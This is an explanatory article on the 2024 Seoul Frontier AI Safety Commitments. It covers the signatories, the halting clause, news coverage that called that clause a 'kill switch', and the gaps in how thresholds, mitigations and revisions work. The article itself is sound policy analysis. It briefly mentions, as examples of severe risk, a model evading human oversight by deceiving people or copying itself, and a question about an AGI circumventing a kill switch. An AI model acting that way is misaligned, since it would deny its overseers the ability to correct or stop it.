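# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the "kill switch" headlines

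## What the companies signed in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments secured and announced the promises. Each company promised to publish a policy on severe risks from its most capable models and to set the point at which such a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that point. Some news reports called this last promise a "kill switch".

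### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit, which the British government convened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.

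The Bletchley declaration was an agreement between states, and companies played a smaller part. Seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published safety policies a few days before the summit, and on its second day developers agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Several participants suggested that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis, and left the matter to later summits.

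*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that the government refrained from regulating the development of the most advanced models, though it set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and hosted the first summit. So when it went to Seoul six months later, it was asking companies for promises that no British law required.

The AI Seoul Summit ran on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual session of leaders on the first day, and the two countries' technology ministers, Lee Jong-Ho and Michelle Donelan, chaired a session of ministers on the second. The summit produced several documents with similar names. The promise to stop that made the headlines is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted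 the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which set out governments' plans to work on their own risk thresholds. A second company pledge, dated 22 May, opens with the companies' role in fostering the AI industry and is reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024).

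### The signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed the sixteen original signatories. Four more companies signed later. The table groups all twenty by headquarters country.

| Country | Signed in May 2024 | On the list from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
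| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original sixteen signatories had already taken part in the Bletchley session on testing, judging by the names in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were new, and they account for most of the geographical spread the two governments advertised.

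According to a note on the official web page for the text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the government added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025. The news service MLex (2025) reported the change the same day and identified the new companies as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The public list therefore grew three days before the follow-up summit in Paris opened, but this does not establish when each company agreed to the commitments.

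Only one Chinese company signed at first. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the low turnout did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. The Chinese government sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign either the leaders' declaration or the ministers' statement. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the auspices of a state think tank. One of them was DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025 and which has not signed the Seoul commitments. Singer finds sentences in the Chinese text that are almost identical to the Seoul text, with similar promises to attack one's own models in search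 of weaknesses and to be open about their limits. But the Seoul text centres on red lines and on what a company will do when a model reaches one, while the Chinese text gives more space to data security and open-source models. Singer tentatively suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

### The promise and its vocabulary

The commitments consist of an opening passage, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them from a copy of September 2024. The numbered paragraphs are grouped under three "outcomes": companies will identify and manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it with outsiders. The opening passage adds a list of good practices, such as guarding against insider threats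 and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and lets companies change their approach later if they explain the change in public.

The commitments apply only to **frontier AI**, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. A model that writes software, explains chemistry and drafts contracts as well as the best on the market qualifies, but a program that only reads X-rays does not, even if it reads them better than any doctor. Because the definition depends on what the best models can do at the time, a model that qualified in May 2024 may not qualify two years later. The commitments therefore mainly affect the few companies competing for the lead, while a signatory whose models are well behind currently has little to apply them to.

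The risks in question are severe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports examples that the ministers gave in Seoul: a model might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Anthropic (2023) had defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

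A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit such risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. The signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and had counted twelve published ones by December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. They typically describe which dangerous abilities the company looks for, how and when it tests for them, how it protects the model from theft and misuse, and who inside the company checks that staff follow the policy.

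The framework includes a **threshold**, the point at which the company would regard a severe risk as intolerable unless it had adequate safeguards. The company sets this point itself, with input from what the Seoul text calls "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as METR quotes it, is a model's ability to give significant help to people with an ordinary science degree who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many frameworks define thresholds by what the model can do, as this one does. The Seoul text also allows a company to define them by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model.

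A **mitigation** is a measure that lowers the risk. The company might train the model to refuse questions about culturing a pathogen. It might also secure the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the company's controls. The **residual risk** is the risk that remains after these measures. Users find wordings that get past a refusal, and thieves sometimes steal the weights, so the residual risk in this example is the chance that one of them gets real help with a weapon.

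These terms apply in sequence. Suppose tests show that a new model could guide a science graduate through making a weapon. Under a framework with a threshold like Anthropic's, the company must then add mitigations and judge the residual risk. If it judges that risk to be low enough, it may continue. The last sentence of paragraph IV, the halting clause, applies only if no available mitigation would bring the risk below the threshold. In that case, the company must neither develop the model (build and train it) nor deploy it (put it into use).

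### What was new for the leading laboratories

Most of this was familiar to three of the sixteen companies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy centered on a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is a commitment to pause scaling models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outgrow the company's capacity to follow the procedures for their level. The company added that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

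OpenAI had also adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. In the government's press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, pointed to the framework and described the Seoul text as a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like it. Google DeepMind was the last of the three to publish a policy. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it on 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge. The policy set "critical capability levels" in four areas (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research). Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted that the company would discuss them in Seoul the following week.

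The Seoul commitments took a practice that three leading laboratories had developed themselves and extended it to thirteen other companies, with a deadline. According to the press release, companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". The idea of stopping was also not new to Anthropic. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did accept a common outline against which outsiders could compare their policies. They also made a promise jointly with competitors in front of two governments, whereas before each had been held only to its own document.

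### Three things a "kill switch" could be

A kill switch is ordinarily a device that shuts down a running machine, such as the red button beside a factory saw. For AI, it would turn off a working system. The idea came up at the earlier summit at Bletchley, where participants discussed risks that arise only once a model is in use. The chair's summary records the suggestion that any AI in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, should have "an infallible off-switch". Whether such a switch exists depends on engineering and access. A company can cut off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has released for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3 a month before Seoul.

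"Kill switch" could also mean a company's own rule to stop building or releasing a model under certain conditions, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause or the halting clause. People in the company, rather than a device, compare test results with a threshold the company wrote and decide whether to stop. The rule applies mainly before the model's public release, and it depends on the company's willingness to apply it when that is expensive and to leave it unchanged. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

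A kill switch could also mean that a regulator, court or minister has the legal power to order a company to stop, whatever the company thinks of its own test results. Bletchley participants had also raised a similar idea, that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" that the model had to pass before release. In the Seoul text, governments are advisers on thresholds, possible testers and recipients of information that a company would rather not publish. The text contains no gates and gives governments no authority to order a halt.

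## How the pledge was announced and became a "kill switch" in the news

### The government's release

The UK government gave the promise to stop a prominent place from the start. Its press release of 21 May listed three points about the new commitments at the top, and the second was that "in the extreme" leading companies would not develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. The other two covered the number of companies involved and their promises on governance and transparency.

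Further down, the government quoted part of the halting clause and said it applied in "the most extreme circumstances". A reporter who read only the release would have known that the stop was a last resort but could easily have missed that the pledge was voluntary. The government did not use that word for the Seoul commitments in its own text. It appears only in the statements of Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, two of the 25 people it quoted.

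Thirteen of the 25 spoke for signatories. The release has no statement from the other three signatories, Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung. None of the thirteen used the phrase "kill switch" or mentioned halting a model, and neither did Rishi Sunak, Michelle Donelan or the Korean minister, Lee Jong-Ho.

The company representatives talked about other things. Tom Lue, general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind, expected the commitments to help establish "important best practices". Anna Makanju of OpenAI particularly welcomed their emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks. Makanju and Smith were pointing to the pledge's flexibility, which is nearly the opposite of a fixed point at which a company must stop.

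Nick Clegg of Meta used his statement to promote Llama 3, the company's latest open model, and the benefits of "democratizing access". Najwa Aaraj, who headed the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, also restated a commitment to open-source models. Both were promoting open release, which rules out a kill switch in the ordinary sense. Aidan Gomez of Cohere welcomed the shift in attention to misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. He wanted companies to consider all possible risks but to put most effort into the likeliest problems. The halting clause, by contrast, deals with the most severe risks, however unlikely.

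Only Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and the lead author of an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt. He was pleased by "companies' commitments to halt their models where they present extreme risks" until the companies could make them safe. Bengio, who was not a signatory, added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary promise. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, praised the agreement to set "red lines" but did not mention a halt.

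Quotations in a press release are weak evidence of what a company thinks, because public-affairs staff usually draft them and officials may trim them. All thirteen companies had also agreed to a text that contained the halting clause. In their statements, though, they chose to advertise other parts of the pledge.

### How the companies presented the pledge elsewhere

Google DeepMind published *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) on its website the day before the summit. Lue wanted governments to agree on common ways of testing models and to avoid a "patchwork" of national regimes. He also proposed giving the scientific report a permanent status, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel. He described the company's new Frontier Safety Framework as a set of protocols for spotting dangerous abilities and mitigating them. Although he had more room than a press release allows, he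 did not discuss what would happen if mitigation failed.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as a call to "safely develop and deploy" frontier models while sharing information about mitigations, in line with steps it had already taken. This description emphasized building carefully, whereas the British government had highlighted a promise not to build. OpenAI then listed ten of its practices, from protecting children to defending elections. The first included a rule against releasing a model above "Medium" risk on the company's own scale until safety measures had brought the score back down. That is a real condition on release, but OpenAI presented it as an existing practice, and the post contains no similar condition on development.

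In a November 2024 overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2024) listed the practices that it thought met each pledge. For Seoul, it cited its capability thresholds, the abilities that would create "intolerable levels of risk" under its existing safeguards, and said it would respond by adding stronger safeguards. The overview does not mention pausing, which is surprising because a year earlier Anthropic had heavily emphasized its commitment to pause.

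OpenAI was more explicit just before the Paris summit, and included a limit on development in its account of how it was keeping its promises. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) states that the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. It adds that a committee of OpenAI's board could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

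Microsoft made the connection to Seoul most directly, tracing its policy to the pledge in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and keeping that passage in the next version. That version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), commits the company to "pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation practices have caught up. This is close to the halting clause in substance, though "pause" sounds milder than not developing a model "at all".

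No executive in these passages calls the promise a kill switch or tells the public to feel safer because the company has agreed to stop. The documents come from only four of the sixteen companies and include no interviews, so someone may have used the phrase elsewhere. But on this evidence, the companies did not supply it. The most likely reason they didn't describe the pledge this way is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind saw it as an endorsement of policies they already had. It is also awkward to promote a product by describing when it would be too dangerous to make.

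### From "pulling the plug" to "kill switch"

The early reports were cautious. At 10:42 GMT on 21 May, MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai among expanded signatories* (2024) summarised the pledge as a promise to publish frameworks, including the circumstances in which developers "may not deploy a model". This is weaker than the text of the pledge, which also covers development. The Associated Press' *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI*, filed before the leaders met, already used a more vivid image, with the companies "pulling the plug" if they could not rein in the most extreme risks.

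A fuller version followed after the session. In *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit*, Kim and Chan kept the earlier reference to a plug and added one to a kill switch. They wrote that in extreme cases companies "will have to hit the kill switch" and stop developing or deploying their models if they cannot mitigate the risks. The second half of the sentence correctly explains the first. Kim and Chan added the words "will have to", which are accurate in that the pledge would require a company in that position to stop. But the words also suggest that someone could force it to stop, and no one could under the Seoul text. Kim and Chan had addressed this a few paragraphs earlier, where they called such promises "lofty-sounding but non-binding".

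Other outlets reused the agency's story, sometimes only in part. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* reprinted it with the warning included. VOV World, the international service of Vietnam's state radio, ran the kill-switch sentence almost word for word, two paragraphs after a reference to a British government statement, so a reader could have taken the phrase for official language.

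The phrase had also reached a headline by that afternoon. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) appeared in the American business magazine Fortune. In the full headline, the switch's purpose was to prevent "Terminator-style risks", a reference to the 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which an AI system turns on humanity. People facing such a machine would want a device that shuts it down, so the reference encourages readers to take "kill switch" in its most literal sense.

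The article itself includes caveats that are missing from the headline. Sloan wrote of a "so-called kill switch", which suggests that the phrase was already in use, and explained that the term referred to a policy. He warned in the opening paragraph that the talks would "only go so far" without strict legal provisions. In the next, he noted that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and did not cover companies that had stayed out.

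Sloan's explanation has a different problem. He wrote that companies would halt development of models "deemed to have passed certain risk thresholds", which leaves out mitigations. Under the Seoul text, a company may continue if its safeguards bring the risk back below its threshold, but a reader of Sloan's sentence would expect it to stop. Sloan's wording also leaves out that the company itself does the judging. He quoted the halting clause in full a little later, so an attentive reader could have corrected the first mistake.

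About ten hours later, the Indian news site Firstpost published Das (2024), *AI Seoul Summit*, with a headline in which Google, OpenAI and others were "to add a 'kill switch' to AI". The word "add" implies a device, but the body of the article describes a policy. It follows Sloan's article so closely that it repeats two of his mistakes. Both articles put the Bletchley summit in October, when it took place in November, and both call the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the "Frontier Model Foundation". The Firstpost headline is therefore poor evidence that a second newsroom had looked at the pledge and found a device in it. More probably, someone rewrote a headline about an agreement and changed its meaning.

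Other writers made the promise sound more certain. Brown (2024), in *Google, OpenAI, and Microsoft promise to never destroy humanity*, told readers of the British outlet GB News that sixteen companies had pledged never to develop AI systems that pose an extreme threat to humanity. The companies had promised only to act on their own assessments of risk, and could not have guaranteed a result. Tech Monitor wrote of the "termination of research and development" into products whose risks companies could not mitigate. "Termination" sounds permanent, but Bengio had described a halt that would last until the company made its model safe.

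Several news outlets did not use the phrase "kill switch". The news agency PA, in a report carried by the Jersey Evening Post, copied the government's wording for the promise almost exactly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* put "voluntary" in the headline and explained that companies could withhold commercially sensitive information. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* asked in the same headline whether they would keep the promise, and quoted both the halting clause and the revision clause. The table compares how the main reports described the stop and whether they gave two facts readers needed to judge it.

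| Report | Words for the stop | States that it depends on mitigations failing | States that the pledge is voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Chan (Associated Press) | "will have to hit the kill switch" | Yes | Yes |
| Sloan (Fortune) | "agreed to an AI 'kill switch'" | Only in a quotation | Yes |
| Das (Firstpost) | "add a 'kill switch' to AI" | Only in a quotation | Yes |
| Jersey Evening Post (PA) | "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Yes | No |
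| Computer Weekly | "will not develop or deploy AI systems" | Yes | Yes |
| ITPro | "promised to halt AI development" | Only in a quotation | Yes |

The PA report has the most accurate wording of the six but is the least critical. It opens with Sunak's claim to have set a precedent for global standards, quotes nobody outside the government and does not indicate that the promise is voluntary. Sloan's article, despite its headline, would have left someone who read all of it better able to judge the pledge.

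Computer Weekly scrutinized the announcement most closely. It cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to models they had agreed to at Bletchley. It then asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when mandatory ones would follow. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

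### Fair shorthand or a misleading label?

The phrase "kill switch" is defensible. Reporters were right to pick out the halting clause, because it is the most drastic promise in the document and the government had put it near the top of its release. English speakers also use "kill" to mean "cancel", as when an editor kills a story or a firm kills a product. For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, a policy may differ little from a switch in practice. If "deploy" covers keeping a model in service, a company that stops deploying it cuts off its users, which has the same effect for them as switching it off.

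Reports that avoided the phrase "kill switch" often used a similar image. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) has a restrained headline, but in its first sentence the companies agree to "pull the plug on their own AI technologies". Like Fortune's headline, that wording could leave a reader picturing someone disconnecting a machine that is already running.

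Calling the halting clause a "kill switch" makes the hardest part of halting sound automatic. A kill switch stops a machine with one quick action, so that nobody has to debate whether the danger is bad enough. Under the halting clause, people at the company do have to debate that. Even after the test results are in, staff have to persuade their managers to give up a product on which the company may have spent a fortune.

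The following week, some of the people interviewed by PYMNTS, a news site about payments and commerce, made this objection. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, asked what counts as an unacceptable risk "and who decides?" Vaclav Vincalek, a technology consultant, thought such a policy would need every company to define risk explicitly and provide auditable reports of when it had or had not used its switch. He expected companies to keep pushing the thresholds as their systems approached them, even if the policy had legal backing.

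Camden Swita, head of AI innovation at the software firm New Relic, rejected the label. "This isn't a kill switch", he told the site, calling the agreement "a soft pact to abide by some ethical standards". He was right about the label, but his own description understates the agreement. A company can nearly always claim to have met ethical standards. The halting clause bars two specific actions, developing and deploying, under a stated condition, so outsiders can at least ask whether a company has taken them.

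PYMNTS also asked Swita whether artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could circumvent the kill switch. The question makes much more sense for a device, which a clever enough machine might disable, than for a company's decision not to build the machine. The phrase could mislead even a journalist writing about the agreement, though one interview cannot show how many readers made the same mistake. Swita replied that he worried far more about people, and wondered whether shareholders would sacrifice profits to keep AI safe.

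How misleading the phrase was therefore depends on the sentence around it. Kim and Chan's version is fair shorthand, because they explained the switch immediately and had already called the promise non-binding. Fortune's headline is harder to defend, because its reference to the Terminator invites the literal reading, which is corrected only in the article itself. Firstpost's headline is wrong, because nobody in Seoul agreed to add anything to an AI system.

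The attention to stopping also obscured the companies' promise to publish a framework. That promise had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it, but neither Fortune's headline nor Firstpost's mentions it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on an online AI safety forum, sums up the news as "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." The post welcomes this as about the best commitment available, but complains that people pay almost no attention to what such policies contain or whether companies follow them.

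## What the text requires before a company must stop

The halting clause is the last of three sentences in paragraph IV, and it makes sense only with the two before it. The companies first promise to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. Those processes must allow further development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Finally, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", "in the extreme", if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This is the wording in AGORA's copy, and the UK government has listed no change to it since.

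The middle sentence of Paragraph IV restricts developers more than the headlines suggested. Suppose a model is over the threshold today, but its developer expects to have better safeguards in three months. The halting clause does not yet apply, because it is for cases where waiting will not help, and here mitigation may still work. The developer should wait anyway, because its own process lets it continue only once it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold.

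The full stop applies only if the company itself has set a threshold, assessed the residual risk as at or above it, and concluded that no mitigation can bring the risk below it.

### Setting the threshold

Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" and, "as appropriate", its home government. Under paragraph II, the thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that this government has joined. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. These duties are useful because outsiders can see whether a company has given an explanation and examples. But the company doesn't need the government's consent, so it can keep a threshold that the government objects to.

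The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments do not define "trusted actors", but they define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The British government helped to secure the commitments but is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories. The South Korean government is the home government of two, Naver and Samsung. British officials can advise a company as another kind of trusted actor, but the text gives them no special standing with any signatory.

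Early summaries differed on how much say outsiders would have in setting risk thresholds. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that multiple stakeholders were expected to identify unacceptable levels of risk together. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), wrote that a company's framework would outline the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable. Freshfields is closer to the text, which gives outsiders a chance to contribute but leaves the decision to the company.

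Companies also had no common threshold to adopt. According to the UK government, the countries in the ministers' statement had only "set the ambition of developing proposals" for discussion before the Paris summit. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reported that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. Two signatories with identical models and test results could therefore make opposite decisions while both kept their promise.

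Other dangerous industries don't leave each firm to set its own risk limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits for AI, because setting them means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and choosing how to treat uncertainty, all of which the companies took on themselves in Seoul.

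### Judging the risk

Paragraph I makes the company responsible for assessing its models. The company should consider a model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent evaluators, its home government or other bodies that government chooses. No paragraph names an assessor or requires those who judge the risk to be independent of those who built the model.

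The companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying" it, but before and during training they promise to do so only "as appropriate". This weakens the half of the halting clause that covers development. A company can refrain from building a dangerous model only if it looks for the danger before it has finished building, and the text lets the company decide how often to look. If the first serious tests come after training, most of the development has already happened. The company can still refuse to release the model or train it further, but the text has no rule on what to do with the weights.

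Even a company that tests early and honestly has no agreed method to follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They found that the Seoul commitments, like later laws in the European Union and California, largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined, and that there is no consensus on the state of the art. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways parts can fail, assigning each a probability and combining them. This works less well for a general-purpose model, because people use it in open-ended settings and nobody can list its possible failures in advance. Competent teams could reach quite different estimates for the same model, and whether the halting clause applied would depend on which estimate the company used.

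### Concluding that no mitigation will work

The last condition depends on what "cannot" means. Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will identify and apply mitigations, and under paragraph V they keep investing in better ones. Neither paragraph has a test for when the search for mitigations has failed, so they leave unclear whether "cannot" covers only a safeguard that is impossible, or also one that is ruinously expensive or two years away.

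The middle sentence of paragraph IV matters when a safeguard is possible but expensive. A company that could afford the safeguard but does not want to pay for it cannot claim that mitigation is impossible, so the halting clause does not apply. The middle sentence still bars the company from going ahead, because without the safeguard the residual risk remains above the threshold. British nuclear rules are more lenient in one respect. Koessler and colleagues explain that a plant operating between the two limits must reduce risk only as far as is "reasonably practicable", and may skip measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. The Seoul text makes no such allowance once a risk has reached the threshold, although a company could have considered cost when it chose the threshold.

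It is harder to say whether a company must stop when adequate safeguards are still some way off. The middle sentence concerns whether residual risks "would stay" below the threshold in the future, so a company could argue that it may keep training a model now because it expects to have adequate safeguards by the time of release. As long as it remains optimistic, it never has to conclude that mitigation is impossible, and no outsider has to agree with its judgment either way. Paragraph VIII only requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by saying that they are not involved.

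The text gives no duration for a stop. Yoshua Bengio has described a halt that lasts until the company has made its model safe. That is a sensible inference, because the clause stops applying once mitigations can keep the risk down. But the company decides when that has happened, and nobody else has to approve the restart.

The commitments also contain no procedure for models already in use. The companies promise to assess risks across the life of a model and to monitor whether mitigations remain adequate, so they should notice if a safeguard fails six months after release. Paragraph IV then bars them from deploying the model if mitigations cannot keep the risk acceptable. A strict reader would take "deploying" to include keeping the model in service. A company might answer that it deployed the model six months earlier, when the risk was acceptable, and that the clause covers only new releases.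 The text does not define "deploy" and sets no deadline for withdrawing a model.

### A worked example

The following company and all its figures are invented. It estimates that its new model, without safeguards, would create a 0.5% chance each year of an event with mass casualties. It has set its threshold at 0.1%. It then builds safeguards and judges them 90% effective, meaning that they would remove nine-tenths of the risk. The residual risk is the original risk multiplied by the share that remains:

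0.5% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.05%

This is half the threshold, so the company may proceed. Now suppose that the company judges the same safeguards only 70% effective:

0.5% × (1 − 0.70) = 0.15%

The fall from 90% to 70% triples the share of the risk that gets through, so the residual risk is now above the threshold. If the company has no better safeguard and sees no prospect of one, it must stop. At 80%, the residual risk would be exactly at the 0.1% threshold, and the company would still have to stop because the risk must be below it.

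The answer can change again even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. In the third and fourth rows of the table, the company revises its estimate of the original risk, and in the last row it raises its threshold.

| Yearly risk without safeguards | Judged effectiveness of safeguards | Residual risk | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% | 0.1% | Proceed |
| 0.5% | 70% | 0.15% | 0.1% | Stop |
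| 0.3% | 70% | 0.09% | 0.1% | Proceed |
| 1.2% | 90% | 0.12% | 0.1% | Stop |
| 0.5% | 70% | 0.15% | 0.2% | Proceed |

A revised estimate may be honest. Staff might learn that a step in making a weapon is harder than they had thought, which would justify lowering 0.5% to 0.3%. But a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to look harder for evidence that lowers the estimate than for evidence that raises it. Koessler and colleagues recognise that a threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, but also gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate.

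The single figures also leave out a lot of uncertainty. If the company thinks its 0.5% could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%. With safeguards that are 90% effective, the residual risk would be between 0.01% and 0.25%, and the threshold falls inside that range. The Seoul text has no rule on which figure in the range to use, so a cautious company would use the upper end and stop, while a less cautious one would use its best guess and proceed.

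Real frameworks commonly follow this order of steps but are less precise about numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks commonly require a test of a model's abilities before mitigation and, afterwards, either an analysis of residual risk or a structured argument that the model is safe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve published frameworks and found none that expressed the risk a company would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum rate at which users get past them.

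Most companies instead use thresholds for what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues recommended this for the time being because abilities are easier to test than risk, though they wanted companies to use explicit limits on risk to help set those thresholds. Ability thresholds are hard to apply to the halting clause. If a model can guide a science graduate through making a weapon, a filter that blocks such requests does not remove the ability, so the company has to judge whether the filter makes the remaining danger acceptable. Without a limit on risk, neither the company nor an outsider who disputes its judgment has a figure like 0.1% to compare that danger with.

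### Changing the approach and withholding details

The opening passage, before the numbered paragraphs, says the companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" given "the evolving state of the science in this area". The companies promise to disclose any such changes, and the reasons for them, "through public updates".

Such a clause makes sense because most signatories had no safety framework in May 2024, and a company that could never correct a badly chosen threshold might have chosen a vague one, or none. But the clause sets few limits on changes. A company can loosen its approach as well as tighten it, without advance notice or anyone's approval. Although the clause opens by mentioning science, it doesn't limit the reasons for a change to scientific ones.

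How far a change may go depends on what "approaches" covers. On a narrow reading, a company may replace its tests, safeguards and thresholds but must keep its promise to stop when mitigation fails. On a broader reading, the promise to stop might also be open to revision, because the words in brackets after "approaches" refer to everything in paragraphs I to VIII, including paragraph IV. The narrow reading fits the purpose of the clause better, since new science is a reason to change a test or a threshold but hardly a reason to release a model that nobody can make safe. The wording does not rule out the broader reading, though, and the difference became important when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in 2026.

 

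The clause lets the invented company raise its threshold from 0.1% to 0.2% if it publishes the change and its reasons. But paragraph IV describes the thresholds as "pre-defined", so a company that raised its threshold after seeing a result of 0.15% could be accused of not having defined it beforehand. There is no rule on how far in advance a company must define its threshold.

Lowering the estimate would attract less attention. In Paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The risk exception is easy to defend, because a report on how testers got a model to explain a weapon could help someone repeat it. The commercial exception is more open to abuse, because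 test results can show competitors what an unreleased model can do, and the company itself weighs that harm against the public's interest in knowing.

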